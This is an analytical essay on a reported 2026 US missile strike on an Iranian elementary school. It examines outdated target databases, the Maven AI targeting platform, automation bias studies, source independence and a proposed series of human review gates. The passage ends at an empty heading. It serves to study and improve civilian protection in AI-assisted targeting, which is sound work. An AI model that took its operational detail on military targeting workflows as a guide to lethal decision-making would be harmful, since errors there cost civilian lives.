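On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September carried by the Los Angeles Times.

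The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images described in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* show that the school had a fence and its own entrance by 2016. Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017, while an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the fence went up more than a decade ago. Despite these differences, all three accounts place the separation many years before the strike. By 2018, according to Bloomberg, images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

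In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story, reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody changed the database entry.

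That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for it and for its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. The changeover is years late, and both systems are in use. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found MIDB "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

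Targeting officials used seven-year-old images, according to a New York Times report that Bloomberg cites. Images from about 2019 should already have shown the painted walls and the pitch, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the building, or someone looked at it expecting a military one.

Staff had little time to check the records behind each target. According to The New Indian Express, the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If they had four days and worked around the clock, they would have had to finish one target about every six minutes. Even with several teams working in parallel, few targets would have received an hour of anyone's attention. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The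 Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the same officials. It isn't clear why they expected this.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that some records needed checking again, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and left fixed sites largely unverified. A senior officer had to approve adding a site with such an alert to the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of the report. CNN's sources said that senior commanders gave that approval, and two of the sources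 cited "expediency" as the reason.

### How strong the evidence is

Anyone can check parts of this account against public images and video. Satellite images show the separation and the playground. A video shows a Tomahawk hitting buildings near the school, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite-imagery specialist, told NPR that the damage showed "very precise targeting" and that the strikes had hit almost every building in the compound (Michigan Public, 2026). This makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation.

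Unnamed officials are the only source for what happened inside the targeting process, including the 2019 note, the warnings and their override, and the expectation that Maven would catch old data. Bloomberg's account is stronger than a single leak because its sources include people directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. CNN also reports the note in the separate tool, but its sources could be some of the same people. Most other articles about the strike repeat Bloomberg or CNN, so they add little evidence.

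The two accounts also seem to conflict. Bloomberg reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review, whereas CNN reports that commanders approved targets despite warnings that the data were years old. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development platform but not on the screens of later reviewers. If so, engineers need to ensure that warnings stay attached to the record and are shown at every stage. If everyone saw the warnings and went ahead, better software connections would not have helped.

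The inquiry's report could settle this, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. The investigating officer submitted a first version to Central Command in April. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that by early July nobody had asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

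The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon declined to comment.

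Casualty counts differ too:

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN cited them in July | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, June | nearly 200 | about 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

In March, American newspapers reported at least 175 deaths. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) attributes that figure to Iranian state media. Estimates of total deaths vary less than estimates of how many of the dead were children.

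### People or software?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials who blamed people for the strike. It explains that AI mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. The compound had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades, and human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Newser's summary adds that analysts reportedly missed changes in satellite images of the compound, and either overlooked the school or never entered it in US databases.

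Palantir also denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that aren't in the contract.

Semafor's sources are probably right about where the error began, since nothing published suggests that a model labelled the school a naval facility. But the software may still have made the error harder to catch, because reviewers who believe a program has already checked for old data have less reason to check themselves. That could have happened even if Palantir delivered everything in the contract.

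Testers could have found the misunderstanding before the war. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual requires them to assess whether users can predict what a system will do. For a targeting platform, they could show analysts 20 target records, 10 of them outdated, and ask which ones the software will flag. If the analysts expect it to flag eight and it flags none, either the software or the training has to change before anyone uses the platform to draw up a strike list.

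### Date stamps and expiry rules

The simplest check on a record is its age. If a share h of sites changes use each year, the chance that a description confirmed t years ago is still correct is:

chance still correct = (1 − h)ᵗ

If 1% of military sites switch to civilian use each year, a description confirmed a year ago is 99% likely to be correct, and one confirmed ten years ago is about 90% likely. On a list of 1,000 targets with ten-year-old descriptions, about 96 descriptions would be wrong. An expiry rule that removes any target whose description nobody has confirmed in the past year would keep that number to about ten.

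Deciding which date an expiry rule should use is difficult because a record can show when the image was taken, when someone last looked at it, when someone last edited the entry, and when someone last confirmed what the site is for. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the edit date but doesn't confirm how the building is used. At Minab, people reportedly reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the database. If each review had renewed the record's date, an expiry rule would have treated the record as current. A check should renew the date only if it establishes the building's current use and the evidence is attached.

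Expiry rules also create work for analysts. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there, according to the June report in the Los Angeles Times. A force that adopts a one-year limit without enough analysts will have a database full of expired records when a war begins, and its commanders will face strong pressure to override the rule.

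According to CNN's account, that is roughly what happened in February. The warning was also uninformative. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 records have an "outdated" warning and 30 of those 600 are wrong, an officer who overrides a warning will be right 95% of the time, but nothing on the screen shows which 30 are wrong. A message such as "Last confirmed 2013. New wall and separate entrance visible since 2016" would give the officer a specific reason to stop.

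When analysts can't check everything, the order matters. Updating mobile and threatening targets first makes sense for protecting one's own forces and for not missing the target. To protect civilians, analysts would rank records by:

priority = chance that the description is wrong × civilians likely to die if it is

A remote bunker with a 5% chance of a wrong description and two people inside scores 0.1 (0.05 × 2). A building in a town with the same chance of error and 150 people inside scores 7.5, so an analyst should check the building first, even though it can't move or shoot. The force needs both rankings, and it can keep a building off the first day's list until an analyst has checked it.

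### Tracing where a description came from

A record needs provenance, a trail from each statement back to its original evidence, because a date shows only how old a description is and not the evidence for it. Along with the words "Revolutionary Guard facility", the entry would include the image or report that the description came from, who interpreted it and when, and every later document that repeated it.

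If an analyst withdraws or corrects the original evidence, software can use this trail to find every target record that depends on it. It can also trace apparently separate reports back to see whether they came from the same original report. If a dozen of Maven's data sources took a building's description from MIDB, a user would see a dozen matching entries but have only one piece of evidence.

At Minab, provenance would probably have shown that the classification dated from when the school and the base were one compound. Someone would still have had to check a newer image or another source to learn that the building was now a school.

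### How much does a second source add?

In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles and 100 launchers, a flag was only about 15% likely to be right. Bayes' rule gives the effect of more evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the object is a launcher, divided by the chance of seeing it if the object is something else. The classifier flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, so the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Before any flag, the odds that the object is a launcher are 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. A flag from a second source of the same quality multiplies the odds by 18 again, making them 324 to 99, a probability of 77%.

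Counting vehicles gives the same answer. The classifier flagged 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. The second source also flagged 81 of those launchers and about 25 of the other vehicles, so 81 of the roughly 106 vehicles with two flags are launchers. Requiring two flags removes about 95% of the other vehicles but also nine launchers.

This works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. If the second source repeats the first, it will flag all 585 vehicles again. Its flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher stays at 15% however many times the report is repeated.

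Partial copying does more damage than one might expect. Suppose the second source repeats the first for a certain share of vehicles, chosen at random, and judges the others independently:

| Share of vehicles for which the second source repeats the first | Chance that a vehicle with two flags is a launcher |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% |
| All | 15% |

If even one report in ten is copied, the chance that a confirmed flag is correct falls from 77% to 53%, because a copied report confirms every false flag while an independent one confirms only 5% of them. An analyst who doesn't know how much the sources overlap therefore can't use the 77% figure.

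The reviewers at Minab seem to have been in the situation described in the last row. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all considered the target, but according to The New Indian Express, the same mistaken assumption passed through every stage. If each reviewer started from the same entry, their agreement added little evidence about the building. Just Security points out that a factually wrong classification can't justify an attack, however confident people are in it.

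A source that could contradict the record is more useful in such a case. Suppose a reviewer is 97% sure that a building is military and thinks that it must otherwise be a school. Suppose also that public maps mark 80% of schools as schools, but mark only 2% of military buildings that way. A school marker is then 40 times as likely if the building is a school, so finding one lowers the odds that the building is military from 97 to 3 to 97 to 120, or about 45%. This calculation assumes that whoever made the map didn't copy it from the military's records.

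### Comparing targets with lists, maps and new images

Software can make such comparisons for every target before a person sees the list. The obvious first comparison is with the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. The program calculates the distance from each aim point to the nearest protected site and raises an alert if that distance is too short.

This check might well have found nothing at Minab. According to the targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so if nobody had entered the school there, both the target list and the no-strike list would have been wrong. Military experts told Semafor that the compound's entry would have come off the target list if anyone had identified the site as a school, which suggests that the list worked as designed with the information entered in it.

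The missing information was publicly available. The school had its own website and a marker on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article. Just Security also describes it as clearly labelled on maps. An automatic search of public maps would probably have raised an alert. Some targeting experts favour such a search, and in June the Pentagon announced a project to do something similar with AI agents.

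The search's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 30 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and maps identify 24 of them as civilian. Maps also show a school or clinic close to 97 of the other 970 targets. The program therefore raises 121 alerts, and only about one in five reveals a wrong record. If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes about 60 hours, or one long day for six analysts. Checking all 1,000 records from scratch would take far longer, but the search misses six civilian sites.

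The enemy can edit public maps too. If an alert automatically cancelled a target, an army could protect an ammunition depot by marking it as a school. Someone should check recent images when there is an alert instead. The military also needs to search its own copy of the map, since sending 1,000 sets of coordinates to a public website shortly before an attack could reveal the plan.

Comparing old and new satellite images avoids the problem of false markers. Software lines up two images of the site and marks new walls, entrances or buildings. But it can only find changes made after the old image was taken. The walls at Minab were complete by 2017, so a comparison of images from 2019 and 2025 could have shown almost no change. The software has to compare the newest image with the one that led someone to call the site military, which is another reason to record provenance. A person still has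 to judge whether a change such as a new wall means the site has become a school. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard, according to Sofokleous10's version of the CNN report, so a recent image would have given that person a good deal of evidence.

### Alerts when databases disagree

The analyst's 2019 note was the most direct evidence inside the US government. To show it to a planner, software would have to detect that the note and the target entry referred to the same place.

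A shared identifier makes this easier. The DIA gives each target in its database a "basic encyclopedia" number, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If the note had carried that number, a simple program could have matched it to the entry. Otherwise the program has to match coordinates, which is difficult for a compound. The explosions at Minab were spread along about 325 metres, and one entry might cover all the buildings there or just one. Parts of a compound can also change use at different times. Images show that a nearby clinic was walled off sometime between 2022 and 2024. An entry for the whole compound could be correct for the barracks and wrong for the school and the clinic, so software should match notes to individual buildings.

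The program must then check whether the two entries conflict. "Naval facility" and "elementary school" plainly do, but a search for contradictory categories would miss a note such as "new wall, possible change of use". It is safer to treat any unanswered note about a target as an open question until a named analyst accepts or rejects it and gives a reason.

This depends on links between systems that the Pentagon doesn't yet have. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two of those in which analysts record remarks about images have historically had no link to the official database. The April doctrine calls for shared, standardised target data across the whole force but says that no single system for this exists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope more AI and links between systems will reduce errors.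 The links matter more than additional AI here, because a model can't use analysts' remarks if it has no access to them.

### Target vetting

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. It has to come before the final decision to strike. In the American system, the commander can ask for it once the staff has assembled a list, but it is optional under the doctrine. Several intelligence agencies go back to the original data, look at new images and discuss disagreements about what the target is, according to Point.md's *Разведка США допустила просчеты, приведшие к атаке на школу в Иране*, a Russian summary of the June Bloomberg story.

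This wider review had perhaps the best chance of any check of catching the error, because it brings in fresh images and people from outside the command who may know about a colleague's doubts. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but Bloomberg couldn't establish whether it had started this review. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command that fails to verify its intelligence has no excuse.

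Vetting can still miss an error if the agencies all rely on the same database entry. A better procedure is to give at least one analyst the coordinates and recent images, without the existing description, and ask her what is there. If she identifies a school where the database lists a naval facility, her disagreement is based on the images rather than on a rereading of the entry. This takes longer, so a force could start with buildings in towns and records with open questions.

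A shortage of targeting staff makes these checks harder. Shanahan described targeting as a dying career field that had declined over two decades, and said that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs. A 2016 Pentagon manual on target development warned that a lack of due diligence could have strategic consequences for the United States and its allies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

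### Testing the record checks

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how well the functions work without knowing how many anomalies they missed, how many correct records they flagged, and whether they use any source that the original reviewers didn't have.

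Testers can measure the software's recall and false-positive rate with planted errors. They copy part of the target database, choose 1,000 records that analysts recently confirmed, and change 100 of them to describe sites as they were before a known conversion. If the software flags 85 of the 100 changed records and 45 of the 900 correct ones, its recall is 85% and its false-positive rate is 5%. The planted errors should include cases that defeat each simple method, such as a record with a recent edit date, a school missing from the no-strike list, and a depot that someone has falsely marked as a school.

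The test also has to check whether each warning reaches the last person who approves the target. If the software flags 85 outdated records but only 50 of those warnings appear on the approving officer's screen, the system has effectively caught 50. A gap like this might explain why the CNN and Bloomberg accounts of Minab differ. Testing could reveal such gaps in advance.

To estimate how many real errors the database contains, a force needs to audit randomly chosen records, including some that no software has flagged. Tests with planted errors don't show this. Suppose analysts check 300 random entries against new images and independent sources and find that 12 are outdated. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. A list of 1,000 targets drawn from that database without further checks would contain roughly 20 to 70 wrong descriptions, even if every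 classifier involved had a perfect score.

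## How human review is built into the decision, and when it fails

Even after these checks, some targets on a list will be wrong, and the people who approve the strike have the last chance to notice. The Pentagon's public defence of AI in targeting depends on this human review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March post that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

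Critics answer that a person can approve a target without controlling the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony that an approval button doesn't show human control if the reviewer lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), the notice for a congressional hearing on 16 September, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university.

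A commander can make the final decision and still have no way of noticing that the target is wrong. Approval rates give a rough test of whether reviewers catch such errors. If ten of every 100 recommended targets are wrong and reviewers approve 98, at least eight wrong targets get through. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) discusses what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection. A good figure to ask for would be the share of deliberately planted wrong targets that reviewers reject.

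### What a reviewer needs in order to say no

A reviewer first needs evidence that didn't come from the model. If her screen contains only a label, a score and a paragraph that a language model wrote from them, she can only accept the label or guess whether it is right. The original video or a report from a separate source helps. But Probasco describes a feature of Maven that restricts data by the user's role or clearance, so a reviewer may not be allowed to open the report behind a target. In that case, someone with the right clearance has to check it for her.

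She also needs to know how often the system is wrong in cases like this one. A result such as "in haze, four in ten of these labels were wrong" helps her decide how closely to look, whereas "95% accurate" is close to useless to her, for the reasons given earlier. Rare errors are a different problem, because she spends most of her time approving correct recommendations. If one in 100 is wrong and she reviews 50 an hour, she sees an error about every two hours, after approving about 99 correct ones.

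Training should include practice at finding such errors. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes an eight-hour, hands-on operator course that instructors were developing in 2026. The description stresses practical use and faster decisions. Eight hours may be enough to learn the software, but reviewers also have to recognise convincing wrong outputs, which they can learn only by working through cases where the machine fails.

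Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject a target without asking permission, and an interface that doesn't discourage her from using it. Operators click through Maven's Target Workbench to approve or reject targets, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a written reason and a call to a superior, a tired reviewer will approve more targets. Designers can require equal effort for both answers, leave neither selected in advance, and keep the approval button inactive until the reviewer has opened the original image. The inactive button prevents her from approving targets without opening the image, though she may still not look at it carefully.

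### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. To measure it, researchers need cases in which the machine is wrong and the person could have known.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, most participants received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In the rounds with advice, participants changed their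 answers 23% of the time.

About half of the advice was right, so that 23% measures how much people relied on advice, whether right or wrong. To isolate the bias, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) looked at wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

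| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the better measure, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. It also accounts for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill in practice. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% for the cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

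These figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. The public's figure is less alarming than it looks. Their 52% score on questions with two possible answers was close to guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

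Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is open to doubt because the cadets' results seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which would make about 524 rounds with advice, and the results cover 516. If matching rounds were included, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

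The comparison between the cadets and the public is sounder, but it rests on only 20 cadet errors. The cadets weren't working target analysts. They volunteered for a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and a small course bonus for finishing, and they took it three years after the public did. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert.

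Older experiments found larger effects. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants looked at scanning results and named the person they thought was a terrorist. Almost nobody chose person C unaided, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), random advice from a robot lowered accuracy by about 20% in two simulations of decisions to use deadly force. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy, so bad advice may more easily persuade people to spare an enemy than to kill a civilian.

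People who care about a task and know it well seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, though its subtotals don't quite add up. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. Target analysts resemble those experts in knowledge and motivation but may have far less time, and the survey doesn't cover that difference.

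### What reduced the bias and what did not

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who were better at the task relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This is a reason to train reviewers to recognise vehicles without software, and to keep testing whether they can.

General knowledge of AI had a less regular effect. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A short course could therefore make novices rely on the system more, but the study didn't test this, because it compared different people at one time and didn't train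 anyone.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Among comparable members of the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets would presumably also have trusted a supplier's false claim of thorough testing.

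Greater accuracy can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. They also cite a 2025 review, which found that the most effective designs made users verify outputs independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. The finding about explanations fits the earlier concern that explanation maps can look convincing beside a wrong label.

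Withdrawing a faulty AI doesn't immediately stop reviewers from making its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. The errors didn't decline in later trials, and they spread to ambiguous cases. If a force withdraws a faulty model and returns to manual review, it should retrain and retest the reviewers who used that model.

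### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

If software sends 1,000 recommendations an hour to 20 reviewers, each reviewer gets 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. In that time she could read a short summary and look at one image, but probably not open an older image, trace a report to its source and ask a colleague.

Both numbers are associated with Maven but come from different settings. The 20 people are the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, in the comparison with the much larger cell of 2003. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, making that comparison. Probasco, whose team interviewed members of the corps and watched an exercise, also reports it.

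Probasco writes that army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. She doesn't attribute the goal to a named officer or assign it to the 20-person cell. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated it as a goal. Later, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* described Maven as already able to nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The 72 seconds are therefore an illustration, and nobody has reported them as any unit's actual review time.

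Other reported rates allow much more time. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, gives 300 to 500 targets a day for the campaign against Iran after its first three weeks. If 20 reviewers were always on duty, they would have 480 working hours a day between them:

| Rate | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| 500 a day, the upper end of the later pace of strikes | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 a day, the strikes on the first day | 29 minutes |
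| 5,000 a day, the reported capacity with language models | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour, the army's goal | 72 seconds |

The first two rows are too generous because they count only targets that the force struck, and reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. The actual number of reviewers isn't public. Still, the table suggests that a force can strike hundreds of targets a day without cutting the review of each target to seconds, as long as it has enough reviewers and the software doesn't give them too many weak candidates.

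Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that users of Lavender had only seconds to decide on each strike. They say the use of the system instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

Supporters of Maven argue that speed needn't reduce the quality of judgement, and CSIS agrees. Its best evidence is a remark by Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst who took ten hours over a target spent 18 minutes on analysis. If software gathered all the data instantly, she could handle 33 targets in the same ten hours and still spend 18 minutes on each. But 20 such analysts would get through only about 67 targets an hour. To reach 1,000 an hour, they would have to cut their analysis to about 1.2 minutes per target.

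Reviewers could dismiss weak recommendations quickly to leave more time for the rest. If 800 of the 1,000 recommendations took 10 seconds each to dismiss, reviewers would have 5 minutes and 20 seconds for each of the other 200. But if so many recommendations are that weak, raising the software's threshold would be better than having people dismiss them.

### Showing the label first or asking for a judgement first

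An interface can show the reviewer the model's label straight away, or it can ask her what she sees in the image before revealing the label. Asking first makes her answer a separate piece of evidence from the model's label.

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. If a reviewer who can't see the classifier's label recognises 85% of launchers and mistakes 10% of other vehicles for launchers, she approves about 77 launchers and 50 other vehicles, and 61% of her approvals are right. If she sees the label first and defers to it in half of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, she approves about 83 launchers and 272 other vehicles, and only 23% of her approvals are right. Without any review, 15% of the flags were right, so seeing the label first removes most of the benefit of review.

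The size of that effect is invented, and none of the experiments above measured it. Horowitz and Kahn always asked for the person's judgement first, as did Kahn and colleagues. In the terrorist experiment, participants saw the AI's choice before they answered, but the task and the participants were so different that its 35% can't be compared with the cadets' 8.3%.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's takes longer, and a person who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

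The reviewer's judgement isn't fully independent, because she knows the software flagged the vehicle she is checking. Designers can reduce this effect by mixing in vehicles that the software did not flag. They can also treat any disagreement between the reviewer and the software as a reason to collect more evidence, so that neither judgement is accepted automatically.

A force could settle the question for its own reviewers by randomly assigning them to the two designs. If reviewers accept 18% of wrong labels in one design and 10% in the other, the trial needs about 290 wrong labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if each reviewer judges many cases, because one person's answers resemble each other. If the system mislabels 5% of cases, a realistic rate, each group would have to review 5,800 cases to see 290 wrong labels. Testers can plant extra errors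 to shorten the trial, but too many would make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work.

Until someone runs such a trial, asking first is the better choice for buildings and other targets that will still be there in an hour, because the extra minute matters little and an undetected mistake may kill many people.

### A sequence of gates

A review procedure can turn these needs into a series of gates. At each one, a person or program answers a question, and the target goes no further until the answer is satisfactory. The sequence below is a proposal, not a description of how Maven works:

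| Gate | Evidence shown | Stop if | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system within its tested conditions? | Sensor, angle, visibility, compression and software version, beside the tested limits | Any value is outside the limits or unknown | Nobody may use the label to identify the target, but a commander may send a drone to look |
| Did an automatic check raise an alert? | The alert, the reason for it and the original image | An alert has no answer | A senior analyst who examines the original image |
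| Is the record current? | When and how someone last confirmed it, and other analysts' open notes | The confirmation is too old, or a note has no answer | The commander, only if troops are in immediate danger |
| Does an independent source agree? | The reviewer's own judgement before she saw the label, and other sources traced to their origins | The sources disagree or share an origin | The commander, only if troops are in immediate danger |
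| Has a person judged the attack lawful? | The target's status, the people nearby, the expected harm and other ways to attack | The status is in doubt, or the expected harm is excessive | Nobody, but the commander may change the plan and ask again |
| Does the log contain the reasoning? | Each answer, with names, times, reasons and overrides | An entry is missing | Nobody, though a voice recording will do during a fight |

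Quick automatic checks come first, so that people don't spend time on cases a program can rule out. If a reviewer stops a target, someone else decides whether to override her, because she is under the most pressure to finish the list and could otherwise dismiss her own doubts. Each override includes a name and a reason.

The first gate has no override for identification at any rank, because nobody knows the system's error rate outside its tested conditions. Probasco reports that during the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Their attention was valuable, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard, since a less experienced crew might not notice.

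A gate works only if the software withholds the coordinates from weapon assignment until the reviewer answers. Maven already routes requests through the chain of command and limits what each user can see, so in principle it could also limit who can clear each gate. According to CSIS, a user can select a detected target, choose a weapon and order the strike in the same interface. This makes an enforced stop between the steps more important.

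### One doubtful truck

Suppose the software labels a vehicle beside a bakery as a military truck, with 97% confidence. The target passes the first gate because the camera angle and compression are within the tested limits and visibility is 8 km, above the 5 km minimum. It passes the second because no automatic check has raised an alert.

The third gate stops it. The attached record reads "truck of a supply unit, regularly at this address", but the last confirmation is 14 months old, and the force accepts vehicle records for only one day. No troops are in danger, so the commander can't override the gate. The intelligence officer sends a second drone, which arrives 12 minutes later and films the vehicle from the other side, where people are loading trays of bread.

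At the fourth gate, an intercepted message seems to support the record, but the officer traces the words "supply unit" in the report on that message to the same old entry, so the two documents count as one source. The reviewer, who saw the new video without the model's label, has called the vehicle a delivery van. Because the sources disagree, the target comes off the list before the commander has to decide whether attacking it would be lawful. The officer corrects the record and logs the reason.

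If the drone had instead filmed soldiers loading shells, the record would have been current and supported by an independent source. The target would then have reached the fifth gate with about 15 people queuing outside the bakery. The commander and her legal adviser might have chosen to follow the truck and attack it on an empty road, although it might have got away. If they had gone ahead, the log would have included their reasons for expecting the road to be empty.

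A reviewer with 72 seconds to decide couldn't have waited 12 minutes for the second drone. She would have had to base her decision on a high-confidence label and a record that matched it.

### When delay costs lives

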